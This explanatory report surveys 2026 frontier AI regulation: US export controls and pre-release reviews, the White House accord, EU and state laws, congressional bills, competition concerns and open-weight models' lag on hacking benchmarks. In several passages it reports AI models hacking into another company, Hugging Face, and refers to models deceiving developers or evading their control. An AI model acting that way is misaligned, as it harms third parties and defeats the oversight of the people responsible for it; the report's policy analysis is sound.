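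The order showed customers abroad that the US government could, without warning, cut off a service they relied on. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned over lunch with Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI at the G7 summit in June that such a power would harm the American AI companies as well as the economies that build on their models.

### Is using a model an export?

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known US use of export controls of this kind. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why the order's legal basis was doubtful, using the text of the letter that Bloomberg published on June 16.

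The US Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets its Bureau of Industry and Security privately tell one company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of export. The rule Commerce cited covers military-intelligence uses by a defined group of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the letter applied to citizens of every foreign country and did not specify any military use. Commerce also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

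Neither provision settles whether a person who uses a model has received an export. Under US rules, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States makes a "deemed export" to that person's home country. This rule could well apply to a foreign Anthropic employee who works with the model's weights. A customer, however, sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the weights or code. The bureau has said that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

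The government's best reply is probably that foreign companies could use distillation. If a company can collect enough of a model's answers to train a copy, letting it use the model may come close to handing over the technology. Anthropic itself has complained of Chinese developers doing this. But the same rules exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports. A skilled engineer can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct source code from object code, and regulators have not treated that possibility as a release. The comparison seems to favour Anthropic's customers, though a court could treat distillation differently.

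Other laws fit no better. Commerce could in principle have put the models on its list of controlled items, but the category for model weights was part of a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025. The main sanctions statute protects "informational materials", which may include a model's answers. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on June 23. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may leave the court with little to decide.

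### OpenAI holds back GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, but instead gave the models only to a small group of partners that it had disclosed to the government. OpenAI said that officials had requested this, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced it as "bad news". According to *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk consultancy RANE, OpenAI did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default but considered it the best way to reach a wider release. The administration approved a broad launch on July 8, and OpenAI released the models the next day.

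No public order required OpenAI to wait. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues none was needed because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he calls the export controls an implicit threat against every future frontier model. Google also said in July that it had given the government early access to a model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber.

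The events of June and July strongly support one part of the case for regulating developers. Officials knew exactly whom to contact. Anthropic could withdraw its models within hours because they ran on servers it controlled, and action against one company was enough to influence its closest rival. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in the same month with weights that anyone could download, so officials could not have recalled it by sending a letter.

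They are much weaker evidence that officials can tell which models are dangerous. If Anthropic's account is right, the order removed one company's models while others with the same ability stayed available. The new safeguards may have made Fable 5 safer, but it is hard to say by how much without the government's evidence.

### Licensing under another name?

The administration finished its AI model evaluation framework around the start of August and showed it to companies on August 4. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that these included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. Only participating companies would see the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), so US allies and all other developers did not know what the framework contained. Chris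 McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that the country could not regulate such an important technology with rules that were both secret and voluntary.

Later attempts to get the framework released have failed. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September, but officials still refused to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, published by Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) points out that outsiders did not know which models the framework covers or whether developers may still share models with foreign governments. The question about sharing matters to Britain's AISI, which had helped test Fable 5 before its release.

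De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, accepts that governments may reasonably review models with advanced hacking abilities before release. Michelle De Mooy's complaint is about procedure:

| Question | What is publicly known |
|---|---|
| Which models are covered? | The NSA's director decides, using a classified benchmark; no threshold is public |
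| How long can a review last? | Up to 30 days, but not when the period starts, what can extend it or what happens when it ends |
| Who gets early access? | About 100 organisations had it in August; no selection criteria are public |
| How can a developer challenge a decision? | No procedure is public |
| What will the public learn? | The order requires no public reports on reviews |

Some secrecy is reasonable, because developers could train their models to pass a published hacking test. But governments have long published the threshold that triggers a review while keeping their methods secret. Export rules on encryption, for example, stated the key length above which a product needed approval. De Mooy suggests the same for AI, along with a written explanation of each decision and a right of appeal. Under this proposal, if the government had not finished its review by the deadline, the developer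 could release the model unless officials invoked a specific law to stop it.

Conner calls the whole arrangement "de facto licensing", a view shared by people with quite different politics. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, had taken that view by June 26. Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter called the arrangement "shadow AI policy", meaning case-by-case intervention without clear rules.

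The label fits June and early July well, because two of the three developers that have led on capability since 2023 could not offer their newest models widely during that period until the government agreed. It is harder to judge whether the label still fits. A developer that gives officials 30 days' access and then releases on its planned date has been through a review but has not been licensed. Since the framework is secret, outsiders can't tell whether companies feel free to refuse.

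The secrecy also makes abuse harder to detect. Conner imagines an administration that gives its own party early access to a powerful model before an election, or delays one company's release to help a competitor in which the president's family has invested. There is no evidence that either has happened. But the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Defense Department's attempt to label it a "supply chain risk", so people had reason to wonder about its motives in June. Conner accepts that another administration might legitimately have acted similarly against Mythos, and wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review.

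### The September accord

By autumn the White House was emphasising self-regulation. On September 29 Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed a 308-word agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is now the administration's preferred term for AI.) The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes the four layers of control that the companies promised:

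1. internal controls that monitor models during training and use, including for hacking and for help with biological or chemical weapons
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work
3. an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too
4. an independent committee of the board that oversees the auditors' reports

The accord has no legal force, sets no penalties and puts no agency in charge of supervision, though Trump called it "morally binding". Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, compares it with the voluntary pledges that President Biden obtained from many of the same companies in July 2023. Unlike in 2023, the companies have agreed to let outside experts work inside their development process and raise the alarm. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledges, said the Biden administration knew pledges would not be enough and followed them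 with an executive order.

The companies' recent record gave critics another reason for doubt. In July OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into the company Hugging Face, and Anthropic later disclosed three similar cases involving its own models. According to Sanger, nearly all such incidents came to light only afterwards. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety team, called the accord "no substitute for hard law" in the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls for the industry to* (2026).

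On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, to coordinate federal policy. It has 120 days, until the beginning of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task* (2026).

The six companies agreed to dates for parts of the accord when they met the task force on December 3. Each agreed to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then.

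A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract, before any audit has taken place. The accord does not specify what auditors must test or how independent they must be, and each company chooses its own auditor. Illinois will require audits from 2028, with stricter rules on independence and publication.

The companies were fairly easy to gather, though. Five of the six signatories were among the ten developers whose models were within about a year of the best in August. The sixth, Nvidia, was further behind on models but sells most of the chips. Thinking Machines was the only American developer among the ten that did not sign. The remaining four developers were Chinese, and an agreement in Washington does little to bind them.

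### Who would do the testing?

A government needs qualified staff to review models before release. Sanger calls CAISI a "bit player" and notes that Britain has a far larger and more powerful institution. Saif Khan, a former technology adviser in the Biden administration, told Politico that officials had not hired the experts they needed because they had dismissed the risks. Khan called the resulting system for deciding what gets approved "almost vibes-based", according to the business site PYMNTS.

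The 30-day deadline adds to the problem. The earlier example of a regulator's workload assumed that ten people would spend three months on each major model. Doing the same work in 30 days would take 30 people per model, and twice that if two reviews overlapped, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's might well have in June. The numbers are invented, but a shorter deadline means either more staff or a shallower review.

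The Institute for Security and Technology likewise argues in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that a proposed requirement to test models before release would have real force only once CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier model. The proposal would rely on private assessors, an industry that barely exists. The institute suggests that with only about five frontier labs, government testers could be faster and more independent than private ones. This is one of the clearest practical benefits of having few developers, but only if a government pays for the testers.

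### The EU's formal powers

EU law settles much of what the American framework leaves open. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. It can demand information from a provider and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

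The European Commission can fine a provider that breaks the rules, or refuses to supply information or access, up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% of its 2025 revenue of $4.5 billion would be $135 million. If it earned revenue for a full year at the rate it had reached by the end of July 2026, 3% would be nearly $2 billion. The Commission must first give the provider its preliminary findings and a chance to respond, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

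Most of the detail on how to comply is in a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Companies that sign can show that they meet their duties by following the code, and others must show it in another way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty, but the act still applies to it.

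The EU does not require approval before release, so the Commission will usually act after people have begun using the model. The Commission would struggle to act as quickly as the American letter did, partly because it has to give reasons and hear the developer's response.

A shortage of staff may also limit the EU's AI Office. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff, but many of them work on matters other than frontier models, such as promoting European AI. By December 2026 the office had held its enforcement powers for only four months, which is too short a time to judge how well it uses them.

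### California's first year

California relies mainly on making developers publish their safety frameworks, as SB 53 requires. Anthropic published its framework in December 2025, shortly before the deadline. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That is a small sum for companies of this size, and a public finding that a developer broke its own safety rules might hurt it more than the fine.

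*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks across state and foreign rules. The White House accord calls for similar internal controls but does not provide for publishing or enforcing them.

No information from the incident reports required by SB 53 is public yet. Developers send the reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential and must publish an anonymised summary every year from January 2027.

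Even that summary may leave out incidents people would expect it to include. Under the law, losing control of a model generally counts only if someone dies or is injured. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in at another company that injures nobody, like the one at Hugging Face, might not meet either test.

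### The bills in Congress

The current federal proposals began with the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft from June 2026. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but harmful overall because it would override so many state laws. The override would have lasted three years and applied to state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

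The part on frontier models became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23, seven weeks after the draft appeared. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that this is fast for Congress. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, lists duties similar to those in the states: risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with requirements that depend on the developer's size. One sponsor, Scott Franklin, said that coverage depends on investment in AI research and development, the kind of trigger Ball and Ramakrishnan had proposed.

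By December there were three main proposals, which the AI policy publication Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. Unlike the July bill, none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Testing | Power over releases | State law |
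|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July | Independent auditors | None among the powers its sponsors announced | One national standard for transparency, audits and reporting of catastrophic risk |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Rep. Lori Trahan | Evaluations set up under the new regulator | Government can block dangerous models | Stronger state laws remain |
| MONITOR Act, from Sen. Adam Schiff | Evaluations set up under the new regulator | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Stronger state laws remain |
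| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government can block dangerous models and require limits on how fast capabilities grow | Stronger state laws remain |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to the licensing that Anderljung and colleagues discussed in 2023. It would write into law roughly what the administration did informally in June, so a developer would at least know that it needed approval. The regulator's capacity would also matter much more, because a slow review would delay every new model. Trahan's revised bill would let the government step in against a dangerous model but would set no binding federal safety standards.

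The SAFE AI Act would reach furthest into the companies, because evaluators working inside them could see a model during training, when it may already be in internal use. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. The Institute for Security and Technology considers liability for severe harm essential, because breaching other duties has few consequences without it, but also considers it the hardest part to turn into a workable standard.

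None of these proposals was law in early December, and the SAFE AI Act had only one Republican supporter. The members elected in November take their seats in January 2027, and sponsors must reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in the first weeks of the new session, most of its measures would not apply before the summer of 2028, because they would start 18 months after it became law.

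## Do rules for a few large developers shield them from competition?

Several of the companies that Congress may regulate have asked for regulation, which makes critics worry that it will burden small rivals more than the leaders, or that the leaders will end up writing the rules. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry gains control over the officials who supervise it. Some also worry that concentration is itself harmful, and that governments may stop trying to reduce it once they depend on having only a few companies to watch.

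### The case that rules protect incumbents

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, is the best-known critic. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). In August 2026 he attacked a proposal for an industry body that would test and approve models before release. He said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis were behind it. Sacks called the body a "DMV for AI", after the offices where American drivers queue for their licences, and predicted that models would wait in line while China moved ahead.

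Waiting for approval could hurt newcomers more than paperwork does. Suppose approval takes three months. A start-up that spends $50 million a month and has nothing else to sell must raise another $150 million to survive the wait, while a leading developer keeps earning money from its existing models. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argues that the leaders can also shape the rules because they can afford the lawyers. In his view, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), rules aimed only at frontier labs let those labs keep newcomers out.

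Critics also draw on the history of airline regulation. *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), a column by Erick Erickson in The Alpena News, cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years without approving a new trunk carrier (a major long-distance airline). The board decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge, so existing airlines could argue that a route didn't need another competitor. Congress ended those controls in 1978 and many new airlines started flying, although they still had to pass the Federal Aviation Administration's safety checks. The example is strong evidence against letting a regulator decide how many companies a market needs, but weaker evidence against a safety test that any company can pass. Even so, a slow test, or one built around the leading developers' methods, could still keep newcomers out.

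### Publishing a report or waiting for permission

Most duties in current laws are about disclosure. A developer covered by California's SB 53 has to publish its safety framework and report incidents, but it chooses its own release date. Under a licensing law, it would have to wait for an official's approval. Sacks's argument about a queue therefore counts against proposals such as the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before release, but hardly applies to the state laws.

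The state laws also spare small companies most of the cost, because a developer with less than $500 million in revenue is exempt from the heavier duties. If those duties affect competition below that threshold, they probably help the smaller company, because its larger rivals have costs that it doesn't. A developer takes on those costs when it grows past the threshold, and a compliance bill of $20 million, the invented figure used earlier, would take 4% of its revenue if it had just passed $500 million.

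EU law is more open to the objection because its thresholds don't depend on company size. Birch, the imaginary start-up with $80 million in revenue, would have the same duties in the EU as OpenAI. Even so, it would not need permission to release its model.

The clearest case so far of a government delaying frontier models put the leading developers at a disadvantage. In June and July 2026, American officials delayed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and during those weeks every smaller developer was free to sell to the two companies' customers.

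### What happened after Europe's privacy law

Experience in another industry suggests that small companies can lose market share even when a rule does not drive them out of business. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which became enforceable on May 25, 2018, limits what companies may do with personal data. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) examines the GDPR's effect on the vendors that supply websites with advertising, video, visitor statistics and similar services.

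The researchers chose more than 27,000 popular websites and scanned their home pages 14 times between May and December 2018, over a connection that made the visitor appear to be in France. Software recorded which vendors each page contacted. The researchers defined a vendor's market share as its share of all links between websites and vendors, and used these shares to calculate the Herfindahl-Hirschman index.

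| | Just before enforcement | One week after | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average vendors per website | 14.5 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Concentration index, all vendors | 146 | 171 | 146 |
| Concentration index, advertising vendors | 348 | 436 | 367 |

Within a week, websites had cut the number of vendors they used by about 15%, and concentration had risen by 17%. They mostly kept the biggest vendors. Websites that had used both Google's advertising service and a competitor's, and then dropped one, kept Google's 99% of the time. Excluding Google and Facebook, concentration fell by 6%.

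Most of the effect had disappeared by the end of the year, except in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely. Johnson and colleagues are cautious about the later figures because they had no unaffected group of websites for comparison and only one scan from before the deadline, and websites had already been adding vendors for years. Regulators also issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020. Websites may have relaxed once they saw that nobody was enforcing the law, and stricter enforcement might have made the effect last.

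The GDPR applied to companies of every size, so the study can't show whether an exemption for small ones works. It does show that customers can cause the concentration. The websites chose large vendors, possibly because they thought these were better or legally safer. A hospital buying access to an AI model might likewise prefer a developer with an independent audit to an exempt one without. The small developer could pay for an audit voluntarily, but it would then bear the cost the exemption had spared it.

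### Anthropic's framework and draft bill

Anthropic's proposals are good evidence of what a leading developer wants from regulation. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework, which makes recommendations mainly to the US federal government. Its proposed rules would cover a developer that trains models using more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

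The framework would cover Alder, the imaginary company exempt from the state laws, if more than a quarter of its $2 billion in revenue came from AI. Birch would still be exempt unless its spending passed $1 billion. The real companies MiniMax and Z.ai would probably have been exempt based on their 2025 figures, because neither was close to $500 million in revenue and Z.ai was spending less than $400 million a year on computing for research and training.

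Cesar Fernandez, who handles Anthropic's relations with state governments, told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a start-up reaching $500 million in revenue. WIRED wrote that a handful of promising ones arguably could, because a competitive frontier model now costs billions of dollars. Both can be right, since a company that raises that much money may be a start-up by age but can still pay for an audit.

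Under the framework, covered developers would test for catastrophic risks, publish a risk report every six months and hire an independent evaluator to review it. The framework also offers legislators several ways to block unsafe models, with safeguards against favoritism. For example, an agency would have to hold equally capable models to the same standard, and developers could challenge its decisions in court.

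In the autumn Anthropic gave some members of Congress a draft bill based on the framework. Politico obtained it in October, and CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarise its terms. It gives the government considerably less room than the framework did:

| | June framework | Draft bill |
|---|---|---|
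| Grounds for blocking a model | Missing reports, an inadequate evaluation, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | A foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people |
| Risks that count | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that makes these worse | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, and a model evading its developer's control |
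| Who could block it | An agency, perhaps only through a court | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request |
| State laws | Congress should override them only with a federal law at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures | Overrides state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |

The state rules in the last row are the core of the California, New York and Illinois laws. The draft would also bar every federal agency except Commerce from suspending a model.

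Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" and said the company had done more than other frontier labs by proposing it. But he considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly because it gave officials little power to write detailed rules or to shut down a model in an emergency. He also objected that the auditors would need no licence. Developers choose and pay them, so auditors would have a reason to compete by asking less of developers.

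Others were harsher. The blogger thezvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, collected reactions from people who had read the draft. Ketan Ramakrishnan, who co-wrote the proposal for entity-based regulation, called it "astonishingly bad". Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI safety laws, thought it would leave people less protected than they are now, because it seemed to stop states from suspending a dangerous model while setting a very high bar for the federal government to do so. Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, pointed out that the draft failed the framework's own test for overriding state law. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) noted that the draft would not let the government block a model over harms such as fraud.

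thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces a statement in which Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered some of this. Cimino said that the figures of $1 billion and 50 people came from California's law, that the power to halt a model needs safeguards against abuse, and that the bill would leave export controls in place. He promised to revise the section on state laws and said it was probably time to revisit the thresholds.

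Sacks thinks Anthropic wants an agency strong enough to hold back its rivals, while the safety advocates think it wants one too weak to hold back Anthropic itself. The draft fits the safety advocates' view better, because it doesn't require approval before release and would make it difficult to block anyone's model. The journalist Kelsey Piper read it as a sign that Anthropic fears a president who could stop the company at will, an understandable fear after the events of June. A law like this could fail to protect the public, but it would be a poor way to keep start-ups out of the market.

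Anthropic tries to influence the rules. It spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones, and in July Anthropic (2026) announced that its donations to Public First Action, a group that promotes AI safeguards, had reached $40 million. But the large developers don't lobby as a bloc. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would have freed frontier developers from liability for some disasters, including those that kill or seriously injure 100 or more people, while Anthropic opposed it. Meta put $65 million into the 2026 midterm elections as part of a push against regulation, then took $25 million back. These differences make regulatory capture harder, though the companies could still agree on a weak law that suits them all.

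### Leaders who ask to slow down

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 12, 2026) went beyond asking for audits and argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Amodei's reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company with employee-like access, common limits among developers in democratic countries, and then an attempt at a global agreement.

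WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk all agreed with Dario Amodei. It is less clear how much they agreed to. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Altman promised to adopt the evaluators, while Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right."

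President Trump dismissed the idea two days later. He asked when in the history of business the leaders of an industry had called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", and he called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". Economists usually answer that industry leaders ask for rules they expect to survive but think their rivals will not. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, supports regulation but observes that Amodei's company was winning the race when he asked everyone to slow down. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, also wants rules, but not ones that Anthropic and OpenAI design.

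Antitrust law is meant to prevent competitors from agreeing to improve their products more slowly. Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need the government's support.

Whether a speed limit protects the leader depends on whom it applies to. Leading models have been gaining about 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Suppose a rival is 14 points behind, and the law cuts the leader's progress to 7 points a year but leaves the rival alone until it catches up. The gap then closes in

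14 ÷ (14 − 7) = 2 years

If the law instead holds both companies to 7 points a year, the gap stays at 14 points, but the follower now needs two years rather than one to reach the leader's current level. A limit therefore protects the leader if it applies to everyone, but helps rivals catch up if it applies only to whoever is in front.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, sets out principles for legislation that lean toward limiting whichever developer is ahead. One is a waiting period before a new model may help to build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for models that advance the frontier, and Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* lists another principle, which would let regulators block the training or release of models above certain capability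 levels if their safeguards were inadequate. That is much closer to a licence than the October draft, so Sacks's objection applies more strongly to it.

Anthropic also postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei considers that a real sacrifice, because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is some evidence against the view that his proposals are only meant to hold back competitors.

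### Is concentration itself the problem?

Rules that exempt small companies would still do nothing about the power of the large ones. Narechania and Sitaraman's *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* makes the fullest legal argument that governments should deal with that power directly. It divides the industry into four layers (chips, cloud computing, models and applications) and finds that a few companies dominate the layers that the many applications depend on.

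They expect the familiar harms of monopoly, such as high prices, poor service and companies favoring their own products. They also expect harms that antitrust law rarely considers. A failure at one supplier or location could affect much of the economy. Concentration may also increase inequality and give a few executives great influence over politics and what people read.

They think suing companies after misconduct is too slow, because each case can take years and courts have narrowed the relevant law over the past four decades. They would rather set rules for the market in advance, as governments have long done for railways and electricity companies.

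Narechania and Sitaraman suggest that regulators may sometimes reduce bias more effectively at the model layer than in each application. They don't oppose duties for model developers, but they object to a policy that imposes only those duties and takes the small number of developers as given.

### Remedies and what they would do to supervision

Merger control is the most conventional remedy. If Anthropic and SpaceXAI merged, their shares of the five leading developers' computing capacity would add up to 29.4%, and the concentration index for the five would rise by

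2 × 19.4 × 10.0 = 388 points

Under American merger guidelines, regulators presume that a merger is harmful if it adds more than 100 points to the index of market concentration and leaves the index above 1,800. Computing capacity is not the same as market share, so this is only an illustration, but regulators would clearly have grounds to look into such a merger. Merger control does not cover a company that grows by itself, however, and it is hard to apply to deals such as Microsoft's hiring of most of Inflection AI's staff.

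Structural separation would bar a company from operating in two layers. Google, for instance, might have to choose between renting out computing power and building frontier models. It would lose some of the savings that come from doing both, and customers might pay more. But separation would help with enforcement, because cloud providers' records would be more independent.

A milder rule would mandate non-discriminatory access, requiring cloud providers to offer outside developers the same chips, prices and terms as their own labs. This would matter most to developers too small to bargain. It would not increase the supply of chips, so during a shortage someone would still have to decide which developers got them first.

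Governments could also provide computing power themselves, which Narechania and Sitaraman call a public option. By the earlier estimate, a public cluster of 32,000 H100s could train about four models a year, each using enough computing power to reach the state laws' threshold.

Access rules and public computing would both tend to increase the number of frontier developers, which can bring competition policy into conflict with safety policy. More developers mean more models to review and, if Amodei is right about commercial pressure, more temptation to cut testing short. An official worried about this might approve a merger because one company is easier to monitor than two, or reject a public computing cluster. The laws don't require officials to limit the number of developers, because the thresholds apply to every company that crosses them, however many there are.

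### Is the market open enough already?

The growing number of capable developers and Anthropic's rise past OpenAI suggest that some newcomers can already challenge the leaders, which would make some of these remedies unnecessary. Splitting up companies in such a market could discourage investment without making it much more competitive.

The evidence of competition is weaker for the most advanced models, where only three companies have led, and weaker still for chips, which few companies design. The case for intervention therefore looks stronger lower down the supply chain than among developers. Remedies there would also interfere less with safety rules, which apply to whoever trains the models.

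### Supervising ten or twenty developers

If competition policy succeeded, a regulator might have to supervise 20 frontier developers instead of five or ten. The earlier assumptions imply ten full-time reviewers per developer, so it would need 200. Adding a permanent team of five inside each company, similar to Amodei's first step, would bring the total to 300 people. At an assumed $300,000 per person, they would cost $90 million a year. If the companies paid, as large developers will for New York's office, that would be $4.5 million per developer.

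The sum is small by this industry's standards. Finding the people would be harder, since the EU's whole AI Office had little more than 125 staff in 2025.

US federal supervisors oversee more than 4,000 banks. They keep permanent teams at the largest and examine the others from time to time. Amodei cites these permanent teams as the precedent for evaluators inside AI companies. A regulator could supervise 20 AI developers in a similar way, with permanent teams at the five or six most advanced and regular visits to the rest.

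A regulator can struggle to supervise even a few companies. Very few companies build large airliners, yet the FAA relied on Boeing employees for much of the 737 MAX's certification. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and Congress then tightened the FAA's control over company employees who do certification work. An AI regulator with only five developers to supervise could have the same problem if the only people able to judge a model worked for the company that built it.

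## How long do frontier capabilities stay with the few?

Supervising ten or twenty developers limits severe risks only while nobody else has models as capable as theirs. On current measures, their lead lasts about three to seven months. By then another company, usually a Chinese one, has published an open-weight model of similar ability, and anyone can download it and remove its safeguards.

### Measuring the lag

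Researchers give the same tests to open-weight models and to closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. They then find when a closed model first reached the best open-weight score. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) applies this method to Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. The best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the score that the best closed model had reached six to seven months earlier.

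AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, describes two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short hacking tasks, from exercises for technically minded beginners to problems for people with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. The second was the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that Mythos Preview had been the first to finish. GLM-5.2 kept up with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, ending about level with a model nearly seven months older. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has few such simulations and a model can stall through poor planning as well as poor hacking.

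Lyptus Research used a third method, rating 291 hacking tasks by how long they take a person. It found open models about 5.7 months behind closed ones, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The length of task that leading models can manage has also doubled about every 5.7 months since 2024, so the best open models could handle tasks roughly half as long as the best closed ones.

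The lag is shorter for general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

| Ability | Measured by | When | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Epoch AI | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| General | Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 months, or 8 index points |
| Hacking | AISI | Through most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
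| Hacking | Lyptus Research | 2026 | 5.7 months |
| Hacking | AISI | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking | Barry | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

These figures show no clear trend. AISI's numbers narrowed between 2025 and 2026, but Barry's later estimate is at the top of AISI's range and comes from a different set of tests. Closed models had also made an unusually large jump in April, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and AISI warned that its July result did not predict whether open models would repeat that jump. The May figure for general ability is also a little odd, because eight points is about seven months of progress at the index's long-run pace. The four-month lag probably reflects how fast the leaders were moving that spring.

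All these measures run from one release date to another, so they leave out the time a developer keeps a model to itself before releasing it. If a company uses a model internally for two months before release, and an equally capable open-weight model appears six months after that release, the capability has stayed with the few for eight months.

Running a large open-weight model still takes a server full of expensive chips, or an account with a company that has one. Smaller models later reach similar capabilities on cheaper hardware. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier models from a year or less earlier.

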